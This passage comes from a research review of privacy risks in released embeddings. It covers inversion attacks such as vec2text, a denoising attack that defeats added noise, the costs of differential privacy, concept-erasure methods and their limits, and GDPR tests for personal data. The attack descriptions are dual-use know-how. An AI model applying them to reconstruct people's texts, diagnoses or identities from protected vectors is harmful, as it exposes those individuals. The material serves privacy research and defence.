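S sets all but the strongest entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and D and the offsets b and c to bring ê close to e. In the main AlphaEarth tests, z had 1,024 entries, of which about 16 were active for each 10-metre square. The active entries explained about 97% of the variation in the vectors.

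The entries of z, called features, vary over shorter distances than the original entries. In the two best versions, between 23% and 32% of a typical feature's variation occurred within patches 640 metres wide, compared with 9% for an original entry. The original vectors therefore contain local detail that is hard to see in any single entry. However, few features had a clear meaning. In one version, 80% matched none of the 20 kinds of land cover and terrain that the researchers checked, and 8% matched exactly one.

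Benson and colleagues write that more detailed features "could in principle support surveillance applications", such as finding particular settlement patterns across large areas, but they see no clear route to misuse that the published embeddings don't already allow. Their results support this, because the best entries in the original vectors detected a given kind of land better than the features chosen for the same task (average AUC 0.84 against 0.75). Someone searching for a known type of site could train a probe directly on the published vectors. How well that would work depends on the target, and *AEF-Econ* cites a study of 12 cities in which AlphaEarth vectors did poorly at identifying slums.

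## How much protection does added noise give?

A publisher can try to protect embeddings by adding random noise to them before release. The usual choice is Gaussian noise. For every entry of a vector z, the publisher draws a random number from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation σ, and releases

y = z + n

where n is the list of random numbers. A larger σ hides more of the original vector but makes the released one less useful.

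### Small noise against vec2text

In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack, vec2text, by adding noise to GTR-base vectors and allowing ten rounds of correction. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

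| σ | Search quality | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at σ = 0.01 reduced search quality by 2% and reduced the score of vec2text, which reconstructs text from embeddings, by 87%. Search quality was low even without noise because the researchers cut every text to 32 tokens.

Search held up so much better because only the noise along the query's direction affects it. Noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so with σ = 0.01 and 768 entries it is about 0.28, which is large for a vector of length 1. But a search engine only computes the dot product of y with a query vector q, which is q · z + q · n. If q has length 1, the second term has a standard deviation of σ, or 0.01, so the ranking hardly changes. Vec2text uses the whole difference between two vectors, so all of the noise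 affects it.

Linkage compares embeddings in the same way search does, so noise that leaves search intact probably does little to prevent linkage. Morris and colleagues also caution that a low BLEU score does not rule out inferring coarser information, such as a patient's area of treatment.

Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections and warn that the defence needs precise tuning. As an alternative, they tried rounding each entry to one of about 256 values. This cut BLEU from 63 to 21 on one collection but only from 36 to 27 on another, with search quality almost unchanged. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested similar rounding on deleted vectors that databases had kept on disk. The attack's ROUGE-L score fell only from 0.207 to 0.193, but it was already low.

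### An attack that removes the noise

Morris and colleagues trained vec2text only on clean vectors and noted that training with noise might help it. In 2025, the zero-shot attack ZSInvert seemed to cope with noise. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports token F1 scores of 50–60 for four encoders at σ = 0.01, almost the same as at 0.001. A later rerun on GTR-base scored only 15, so the original result may depend on the texts or settings.

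Yubo Wang and colleagues published the rerun in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* in August 2026, along with a stronger attack. Their attacker can submit texts to the protected encoder but gets only noisy vectors back. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times and measuring how much the vectors vary.

The attacker then trains a network to estimate the clean vector as y + r(y), where r(y) is a correction. Training would normally compare the estimate with the true z, which the attacker does not have. A result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981 gets around this. Averaged over the noise, the squared error of the estimate equals the average of

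‖r(y)‖² + 2σ² div r(y) + dσ²

Here div r(y) is the sum of the rates at which each entry of the correction changes as the same entry of y changes. The attacker can compute every term without knowing z.

Suppose the correction can only shrink one entry by a fraction c, so that r = −cy for that entry. The entry then contributes c²y² − 2cσ² + σ² to the error, which is lowest on average when c equals σ² divided by the average of y². If σ² is 0.0001 and y² averages 0.0004 across the noisy vectors, the attacker does best by shrinking the entry by a quarter. A network can do better because it also learns how the entries vary together.

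Wang and colleagues next train vec2text's first-guess model on the cleaned vectors, then train it together with the denoiser so that the denoiser keeps the information the language model needs. Finally, they train the corrector to compare a cleaned target with a cleaned guess. Cleaning both matters because the encoder also adds noise to every guess. Without cleaning, the difference between target and guess would contain noise of length 0.39 instead of 0.28.

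They trained on up to 7 million texts and tested on 32-token texts with σ = 0.01:

| Attack | Vectors attacked | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | Clean | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | Noisy | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | Noisy | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
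| Denoising attack | Noisy | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

The denoising attack regained 72–78% of the BLEU score that vec2text gets on clean vectors, even though the denoiser alone removed only 24–29% of the squared error. When the noise was twice as strong, the attack still scored 39.7 BLEU on GTR-base without retraining, so varying σ slightly from vector to vector would add little protection. On medical exam questions, which its training data did not include, the attack scored 48.7, compared with 66.9 for vec2text on clean vectors.

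Attacking a public release would often be easier. If the publisher names the encoder and anyone can run it, the attacker can compute clean vectors, add noise to them and train a denoiser on the matching pairs. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes an attack that uses such pairs against language models with obfuscated inputs. The attack filters a noisy vector with a projection that removes much of the noise and little of the signal.

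Wang and colleagues did not test texts longer than 32 tokens or noise above σ = 0.02. Stronger noise might stop their attack, but by σ = 0.1 the vectors are useless for search.

### What differential privacy costs for one vector

Noise chosen by trial and error protects only against the attacks someone has tried. Differential privacy instead sets a limit on what any attacker can learn and derives the noise from it. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for single vectors if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

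P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that both inputs produce any given output with nearly the same probability, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker, before seeing a released vector, thinks it is equally likely to come from either of two messages. With ε = 0.5 and ignoring δ, seeing the vector can raise the odds for one message to at most e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%. A denoiser cannot exceed this limit because it has only the released vector. *DeepInvert* therefore describes its filter as a reason to choose a smaller ε, not as an attack on differential privacy.

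The standard formula for Gaussian noise is

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs. Two vectors of length 1 are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is 4.84, and σ = 2 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 19.4 for every entry. In 768 dimensions, the noise is about 540 times as long as the vector. The released vector's cosine similarity to the original averages about 0.002, far less than the chance similarity of around 0.04 between two random directions.

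*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) replaces the standard formula with an exact calculation. For the same ε and δ, this gives σ of about 14.1, so the noise is still 390 times as long as the vector. Changing the shape of the noise does not seem to help much either. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) describes an alternative that outperforms Gaussian noise in some low-dimensional settings but appears to perform about the same in high dimensions.

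Chakraborttii and colleagues added noise to 768-entry text embeddings and found that recall among the top ten search results was 56% at σ = 0.048 and 0.4% at σ = 0.48. They list these noise levels as ε = 100 and ε = 10, but they took the largest distance between two embeddings to be 1. With the correct distance of 2, the formula gives ε = 200 and ε = 20. An ε of 200 allows the odds to change by a factor of e^200, which is no protection in practice, even though the noise already reduces recall to 56%.

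They also argue that differential privacy fails to eliminate reconstruction, because ROUGE-L never fell below about 0.07. The score was still 0.073 at σ = 484, where almost nothing of the vector remains, so it more likely comes from the common words that fluent, generic text shares with the original.

The small noise in the earlier experiments falls far short of this standard. At σ = 0.01, two opposite vectors are 200 standard deviations apart, and even two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.999 have vectors about 4.5 standard deviations apart. An attacker who can embed both texts and picks the one closer to the noisy vector would be right about 99% of the time in the second case. At σ = 19.4, the same attacker would be right only 52% of the time, even if the two vectors were opposite.

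### Why averages can survive

A publisher who releases only the average of N vectors needs much less noise. Replacing one person's vector moves the average by at most 2/N, so the required σ falls from 19.4 to 19.4/N. With 10,000 people, σ is about 0.002 per entry, and the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.05. That would barely distort an average vector of length 0.5. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) gives a similar example for a timing measure. With ε = 1 and 10,000 users, the noise in the average is about 0.21 milliseconds, while individuals differ by around 100 milliseconds.

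This requires someone to hold the clean vectors and add the noise once, at the end. *Synopsis* (2025) calls this the central model and contrasts it with the local model, in which people who do not trust the collector add noise to their own data. Local noise also cancels out in an average, but more slowly. If 10,000 people each add noise with σ = 19.4, their average has noise of 0.19 per entry, 100 times as much as in the central model. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) prefers the central model for this reason and describes how several parties could generate one shared noise term without any of them knowing it.

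A hospital could act as the trusted party for its own patients and publish an average vector for each diagnosis. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) sorts text embeddings into finer groups and adds noise to each group's sum. Neither release would let a recipient search individual documents or study how one patient's scans change.

### Noise aimed at chosen words

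Researchers who want to release individual vectors have looked for ways to use less noise. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, concentrate it on the entries that reveal what the data owner wants to hide. The owner lists sensitive words, such as names or diseases. The method collects sentences that contain them, makes copies without them, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart while using as few entries as possible. Each entry k gets a weight mₖ, which is high if the classifier relies on it. The probability of drawing a particular noise vector n is then proportional to

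exp(−ε √(Σₖ nₖ²/mₖ))

Entries with higher weights get more noise. The weights average 1, so extra noise in some entries means less in others. Setting every weight to 1 gives uniform noise, which Tsai and colleagues used for comparison.

They attacked the protected vectors with vec2text and counted how many sensitive words it recovered. The table gives their results for clinical notes at ε = 10.

| Information in the note | No noise | Uniform noise | Concept-aware noise |
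|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88.4% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| Symptoms | 82.8% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| Diseases | 70.4% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Age | 58.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |

They measured the loss of utility on other collections. On a test of sentence similarity, the unprotected vectors scored 74.3 and leaked 60% of sensitive words. Uniform noise reduced the score to 60.7 and the leakage to 22%, while concept-aware noise reduced them to 65.3 and 19%. On a search task with financial questions, concept-aware noise cut leakage from 77% to 32%, but search quality fell from 33.6 to 23.5. Concept-aware noise is a modest improvement on uniform noise, but it still sacrifices a good deal of utility. Weaker noise, at ε = 40, left the similarity score almost unchanged, but 48% of the sensitive words leaked.

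At ε = 5, a simple network that predicts which words a text contains recovered 18% of the sensitive words in the sentence-similarity collection, compared with 4% for Vec2text, so testing against Vec2text alone can overstate the protection noise gives. None of the three attacks in the study included a denoiser like the one Wang and colleagues built later that year.

The guarantee is also much weaker than ordinary differential privacy. It replaces the bound e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is a distance between the two inputs, so it gives strong protection only against telling a text apart from similar ones. At ε = 10, the release can change the odds between two texts by a factor of up to 1.65 if their distance is 0.05, but up to about 22,000 if it is 1. The distance also depends on the weight of each entry. If an entry has a weight of zero, the weight is replaced by 10⁻⁶, and a difference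 in that entry counts 1,000 times as much as it would under uniform noise. The guarantee therefore gives practically no protection to information stored in such entries.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that groups or attributes missing from the list may get less protection, and their results support this. When they protected particular weekday names, leakage fell by 76% for those words, 46% for related words and 12% for unrelated words. An owner who forgot to list a patient's religion could therefore leave it exposed.

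Their values of ε are also hard to interpret. Uniform noise from the formula at ε = 10 would have an average length of 768/10, or about 77. Vectors of length 1 could not score 60.7 on sentence similarity under that much noise, so the researchers probably scaled the noise or the vectors differently. Readers can use their figures to rank the methods, but a publisher could not safely copy the settings.

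### Protecting a trained model instead

A hospital may be able to share a diagnostic classifier without releasing any embeddings, but the classifier can still reveal its training data. Margaryan and Gupta consider an attacker who knows every training record except one and uses the released model to work out the last. Their main example is a classifier that stores one vector per class, close to the average of that class's embeddings, and assigns each new embedding to the class with the nearest vector. If no noise is added, this attacker can recover the missing embedding exactly with simple algebra.

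Ordinary differential privacy would hide the replacement of that record by any other. Margaryan and Gupta's version, Ball-DP, hides only replacements within a chosen distance r that have the same class label. An attacker could find out roughly where the missing embedding lies but could not reliably tell it from its close neighbours. For n training records, changing one embedding by r moves the stored class vectors by at most

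2r / (2 + λn)

where λ is a training setting that keeps the class vectors small. The noise is proportional to this limit, so halving r halves the noise.

They tested the method at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with r large enough to cover either 50% or 95% of the distances between records of the same class. The table shows the share of test items that the noisy classifiers got right.

| Data | Ordinary differential privacy | Ball-DP, 95% radius | Ball-DP, 50% radius |
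|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 85.6% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| MNIST | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| IMDb | 56.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| BANKING77 | 27.1% | 52.2% | 63.6% |
| Emotion | 24.6% | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| TREC-6 | 20.4% | 24.1% | 25.0% |

The gain at the smaller radius ranges from 0.6 to 36.5 percentage points. Some of these classifiers remain usable even under ordinary differential privacy, because each stored vector combines many records.

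Margaryan and Gupta gave the attacker ten candidates for the missing record, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. At ε = 2, the attacker chose correctly 9–18% of the time against Ball-DP with the smaller radius and 9–15% against ordinary differential privacy. The theoretical maximum was 20%. At ε = 8, the ranges were 12–41% and 11–34%, with a maximum of 60%. In this test, the noise for ordinary differential privacy was based on a smaller distance than in the accuracy table, so the two sets of results don't show how accurate and how well protected any single model is.

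Outside the chosen radius, the protection weakens with distance. If a publisher sets ε = 2 for a radius of 0.5, the standard formula gives ε = 8 for two embeddings at a distance of 2. Ball-DP does not protect the class label, so if the classes are diagnoses, an attacker could still learn the missing patient's diagnosis from the model. The publisher must also choose the radius without using private data, or protect that choice separately. The guarantee covers only the classifier, so it no longer holds if the hospital also publishes the embeddings it trained on.

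## Can a sensitive attribute be removed before release?

Noise damages everything in an embedding, including what the recipient needs. A publisher worried about one attribute, such as people's sex, could instead try to remove only that attribute, which researchers call concept erasure. Current methods can prevent a linear probe from recovering the attribute, but a small neural network can often still recover it.

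### Projecting out a direction

Suppose an encoder with two outputs has embedded photographs of two women and two men:

| Person | Original embedding | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (3.8, 3.4) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Second woman | (2.2, 4.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| First man | (2.4, −1.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Second man | (−2.4, 1.8) | (−2.4, 1.8) |

The women's original embeddings average (3, 4) and the men's average (0, 0). The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so the direction from the men's average to the women's is u = (0.6, 0.8). An attacker could tell the groups apart by computing u · z, which is 5 for both women and 0 for both men.

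The publisher can prevent this by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along u:

Pz = z − (u · z)u, where P = I − uuᵀ

For the first woman, this gives (3.8, 3.4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Both groups now average (0, 0). An attribute with more than two values usually involves several directions. The publisher converts these to perpendicular unit vectors, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and uses P = I − UUᵀ.

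An attacker can still tell these women from these men. After projection, the women's vectors have length 1 and the men's have length 3, so checking whether a vector is longer than 2 classifies all four people correctly. A small neural network can express this rule, although a linear probe can't.

### From adversarial training to LEACE

In adversarial training, one early approach, developers train the encoder alongside a classifier that predicts the attribute, and adjust the encoder so that the classifier fails. A different classifier may still be able to predict the attribute. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which newly trained classifiers recovered demographic attributes from text encoders trained this way. It also reports the same problem in one version of its own method for face templates. The classifier used in training predicted gender with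 at most 51.8% accuracy, but a network trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works on finished embeddings. The publisher fits a linear probe for the attribute, projects out the directions it uses, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats. This can take many rounds and remove much more than the attribute. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a probe still did better than always guessing the most common category.

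LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removed only 17 dimensions, in a single step. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean vector.

The proof replaces each embedding with the mean of its group. A linear probe's score for that mean equals the group's average score. Common penalties, such as the one for logistic regression, are convex, so the penalty at the average score is never greater than the group's average penalty. The probe therefore does at least as well on the means as on the real embeddings. If all the means are equal, the probe gives every mean the same score, so it can't beat a constant guess on the real embeddings. If the means differ, a probe can do better than a constant by putting a small weight on the difference.

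The theorem applies to the penalty and doesn't limit the number of correct answers. In the example, the women's projected embeddings lie at −1 and 1 along a line, and the men's at −3 and 3. A cut-off at 2 would still classify three of the four people correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find that cut-off, because its penalty is lowest when it gives everyone a probability of 50%.

Many different projections make the means equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

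r(z) = z − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction determines how far to move z along δ. The simple projection P bases that distance only on the vector's position along δ, while LEACE also takes account of the other directions that vary with it.

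Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Removing identity from general image embeddings

George and colleagues measured how much identity information general image encoders keep, then tried to remove it with a projection. They averaged the embeddings of each of 320 people, which should mostly cancel differences in pose, lighting and background. They then subtracted the overall mean, found the perpendicular directions along which the 320 averages varied most, and removed the top 192 from each embedding, or 256 for DINOv2. They then rescaled each embedding to length 1.

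The table shows true-accept rates for people the projection was not fitted to. The target false-accept rate is 1 in 10,000, and the attacker has 16 training photographs of each person.

| Encoder and test photographs | No projection | Projection fitted on the same collection | Projection fitted on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CelebA | 19.8% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| CLIP, VGGFace2 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
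| DINOv2, CelebA | 5.7% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| DINOv2, VGGFace2 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| DINOv3, CelebA | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| DINOv3, VGGFace2 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| SSCD, CelebA | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| SSCD, VGGFace2 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

After the projection, CLIP still gave 10–15% true accepts on CelebA in every version of the test, so George and colleagues' statement that the projection "drives linear access to near-chance" does not hold for CLIP. Chance would be 0.01%, and their example of a privacy target was 5% or less. The theorem behind LEACE helps explain the shortfall. The averages of 320 people can differ along as many as 319 directions, so removing 192 directions need not make the averages equal, and new people may differ along other directions.

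These rates are as imprecise as those in the audit. The separate analysis put CLIP's rate on CelebA at only 7.3% without a projection and 3.5% with it. With one training photograph per person, the projection fitted on CelebA appeared to raise CLIP's rate on VGGFace2 from 3.5% to 13.0%. A projection cannot add information about identity, so that increase probably reflects unstable measurements.

A projection fitted on one collection usually helped on the other, so a publisher could fit it on consenting people and reuse it. George and colleagues also call the identity directions "universal", because the best-aligned directions from the two collections had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weak evidence, because the best match between two random sets of 192 directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space would already be about 0.97.

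Removing many directions reduced the usefulness of most encoders' embeddings only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept 97–100% of their original accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier and 93–101% with a linear one. SSCD kept 85% and 83%, but its accuracy at detecting copied pictures, the task it was built for, fell by only a few percent. LEACE gave similar results. These tests don't measure how well the embeddings would work for tasks that involve faces, such as reading expressions.

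George and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a neural network, which got only 0.5–1.8% on CLIP's projected CelebA embeddings. But the linear probe got 12–15% on the same embeddings, and a neural network can fit anything a linear probe can. The network was therefore probably a poor attack, and its low score is weak evidence of how well the projection would resist a good one.

### What a neural network can still recover

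Öztürk and colleagues ran a clearer test of LEACE on ArcFace face templates. Before erasure, a linear probe predicted gender with 65.1% accuracy and a neural network with 95.8%. After erasure, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 48.0%, about the same as guessing, but the neural network's was 96.0%. This is consistent with LEACE's theorem, which covers only linear predictors, but an attacker with a neural network could still predict gender about as accurately as before.

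Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *FAIRSPLIT*, using a method designed to remove non-linear traces as well. FairSplit tries to remove the attribute while training a fair classifier. It adds a small trainable network on top of a frozen encoder and splits that network's output into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space". The classifier uses only the Fair Space. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, and pushes information about the attribute into the Sensitive Space.

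Shkabrii and colleagues applied it to frozen CLIP features of celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained one version for each of four tasks, such as recognising smiles or wavy hair. With ordinary training, a linear probe predicted gender from the network's output with 98–99% accuracy. On the Fair Space, linear probes scored only 50–64%, where guessing would score 50%. A probe with two hidden layers still scored 89–97% and recovered gender in every setting they tried.

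Training penalised a dependence measure that would be zero only if the Fair Space contained no information about gender, linear or nonlinear. The measure became small, but the Fair Space still held enough information about gender for a neural network to use.

Researchers disagree about how well non-linear erasure can work. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier methods as limited. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear attacker without damaging the embeddings, unless the publisher knows in detail how the data arose. They add that, in the worst case, the attribute could be as hard to find as an encrypted message. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti are more optimistic in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in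 Concept Erasure* (2026). Their method, Obliviator, gradually changes the embeddings to remove non-linear traces of the attribute and tracks how much utility is lost. They report a better trade-off between erasure and utility than earlier methods, especially with embeddings from more capable models.

### Hiding gender in a face template

Öztürk and colleagues propose TEMPER, a method that removes gender or ethnicity but keeps identity, so that a face-recognition system still works. George and colleagues' projection has the opposite aim.

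TEMPER is a linear map that shortens a 512-entry template, to as few as 12 entries in tests. The map starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which templates vary most and uses no labels. Training then adjusts the map to make a classifier's predictions of the attribute as uncertain as possible. A penalty keeps two templates of the same person about as similar as they were before. Without it, training could make the predictions uncertain by turning every face into the same template.

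After fixing the map, Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker on the shortened templates and reported results for the most accurate one. Unprotected templates had a true-accept rate of 97.6% at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000, and the best attacker predicted gender from them with 96.0% accuracy. The table shows each method's true-accept rate when no attacker exceeded 52.5% accuracy for gender, or 27.5% for ethnicity in four groups.

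| Method | Gender hidden | Ethnicity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Best earlier method | 76.7% | 20.8% |
| PCA alone | 5.1% | 37.3% |

Hiding gender lowered the true-accept rate by about 15 percentage points. At a stricter false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the drop was 25 points, from 96.3% to 71.0%. A bank would probably not accept that, though a photo-sorting app might. The loss is much smaller if the publisher can tolerate a little leakage. Allowing attackers up to 55% accuracy on gender raised TEMPER's true-accept rate at 1 in 1,000 to 92.1%.

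Shortening the template to 22 entries with PCA accounted for more than 80% of the drop in the attackers' accuracy, and training accounted for the rest.

The ethnicity result is fragile because it depends on which photographs the attackers trained on. They had trained on one collection and been tested on another. When Öztürk and colleagues instead trained them on photographs of different people from the test collection, every version of TEMPER they tried for ethnicity leaked more than the 27.5% limit. The attackers' accuracy against one version rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Of the two gender versions tested this way, one narrowly failed, and accuracy against the other stayed near chance.

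TEMPER also cannot protect someone whose labelled template the attacker already has, because the attacker can match the two templates and copy the label. Öztürk and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, because a template that identifies a person with a fixed gender cannot be independent of gender.

### What the publisher must know in advance

All these erasers need labels for the attribute they remove. A hospital that never recorded which patients smoke has no labels for fitting an eraser, but an attacker with labelled data from elsewhere could still train a probe for smoking. Removing one attribute also may not remove another. The brain-scan study suggests this, because the encoders that revealed most about identity were not the ones that revealed most about sex.

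The labels also have to be accurate. Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit on a task where ordinary training made the classifier's predictions differ greatly between women and men. FairSplit still roughly halved the difference when 30% of the gender labels were missing, but it no longer helped when 30% were wrong.

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. On new embeddings, the group means will still differ slightly. He et al. show that, for a strong attribute, the squared size of this difference grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of entries in each embedding and n is the number of labelled examples. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can therefore expect a linear probe to recover some information about the attribute.

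A publisher can also undo the protection by releasing two versions of the same embeddings, one without sex and one without ethnicity. Each version contains most of what the other lacks, so a recipient who can match the rows may be able to rebuild the original vectors. If recipients can get the source images and run the encoder, as with LAION's pictures, they can compute the unerased embeddings themselves.

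### When the attribute and the task go together

A sensitive attribute is hardest to erase when it is correlated with what the recipient wants to predict. He et al. study a hospital in New Zealand that wants to share X-ray embeddings for detecting collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had a chest tube, the usual treatment. Of 1,423 X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

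Consider a linear score that averages d points higher for patients with a collapsed lung, and in which the tube itself makes no difference. Patients with a tube will then score higher on average by

0.88d − 0.11d = 0.77d

simply because more of them have a collapsed lung. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. In the simplest case, that leaves two possibilities. Either d becomes zero, and a linear classifier can no longer detect collapsed lungs, or patients with a tube must score 0.77d lower than others with the same diagnosis. In the second case, anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to help work out who had a tube. He and colleagues prove that the conflict holds for every eraser that equalises the group means, whenever the attribute and the task are correlated.

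After LEACE, the embeddings still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. A publisher testing the release could miss this, because an attacker who used only the embeddings predicted chest tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the removal would appear to have worked.

He and colleagues therefore propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and among patients with the same diagnosis it leaked about as much about the tube as LEACE did. The hospital has to accept that recipients can still infer something about the tube from the diagnosis itself. It also needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and the guarantee again covers only linear probes.

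Shkabrii and colleagues measured how the loss in performance grows as the hidden attribute becomes more correlated with the task. They trained FairSplit to recognise smiles while hiding gender, and varied how much more often one gender smiled in the data. They scored the classifier by average precision, which is 100 when every smiling face ranks above all the others. FairSplit lowered the score by 0.9 points when the gap between the genders was 5 percentage points, and by 6.7 points when the gap was 45.

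Erasing gender completely would reduce accuracy more. With a gap of 45 points, any classifier that uses the erased embeddings must have error rates for women and men that add up to at least 45%, so it would be wrong about at least 22.5% of one group.

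## When does the law treat an embedding as personal data?

Neither noise nor erasure makes useful embeddings completely safe, so a publisher also needs to know how much risk the law allows. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so it does not restrict who may use anonymous data or why. A hospital that publishes personal data needs a legal basis and must tell patients what it is doing. Even if the published embeddings are anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for computing them, because patients' scans are personal data.

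Information is personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. If either condition isn't met, the data are anonymous. Identification can remain possible in anonymous data, as long as its likelihood is insignificant in practice.

The most detailed guide to this test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, adopted on 7 July 2026. The EDPB took comments until 30 October and does not seem to have published a final version. The draft's legal analysis and its rules on inference don't mention embeddings, so publishers have to apply rules written for data in general.

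### Does a list of numbers relate to a person?

Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A chest X-ray relates to the patient through its content, and so does a vector computed from it, because a recipient can use the vector to predict the patient's sex or illness. This holds even though nobody can read the numbers by eye, because the EDPB accepts that a link to a person may appear only after further processing.

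An embedding of a thing can relate to a person through its purpose or effect. The EDPB gives the example of a house's value, which relates to the owner when someone uses it to work out the owner's taxes. Google's satellite embedding of a square of farmland would probably relate to the farmer if a bank used it to decide whether to give them a loan, but probably not if someone used it to map crops across a continent.

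### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in EDPS v SRB, concerns comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected the comments and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information that tied each comment to its author. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that finding.

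The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment in September 2025. It held that an opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS had not needed to examine the comments further to establish that link. It also held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot find out who the people are, while remaining personal for the sender. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether they were.

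This reading of the law is usually called the relative approach (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*). Under it, X-ray vectors could be anonymous for a university laboratory that has no other scans of the patients and no realistic way to get any. They would still be personal for the hospital that holds the X-rays and the names. They would also be personal for a cloud company that stores them on the hospital's instructions, because the EDPB applies the hospital's perspective to anyone who processes data on the hospital's behalf.

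### When anyone may download the file

Anyone can obtain a public file. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court of Justice took account of investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader. The EDPB's list of parties who may matter also includes neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. A publisher therefore has to consider the best-equipped people likely to obtain the file. For brain-scan vectors, these include other clinics that have scanned the same patients.

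If a recipient may well be able to identify people from the data, the EDPB treats it as indirectly personal for the sender too, even if the sender can't identify anyone. A hosting service that copies a public file of face templates could not call them anonymous just because it has no named photographs to compare them with.

The Court of Justice disregards means of identification that are impossible, illegal, or take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Cost rarely rules out an attack on embeddings, since many attacks take little money or computing time. The EDPB also notes that most known techniques run on ordinary hardware, though the additional information they need may be harder to get.

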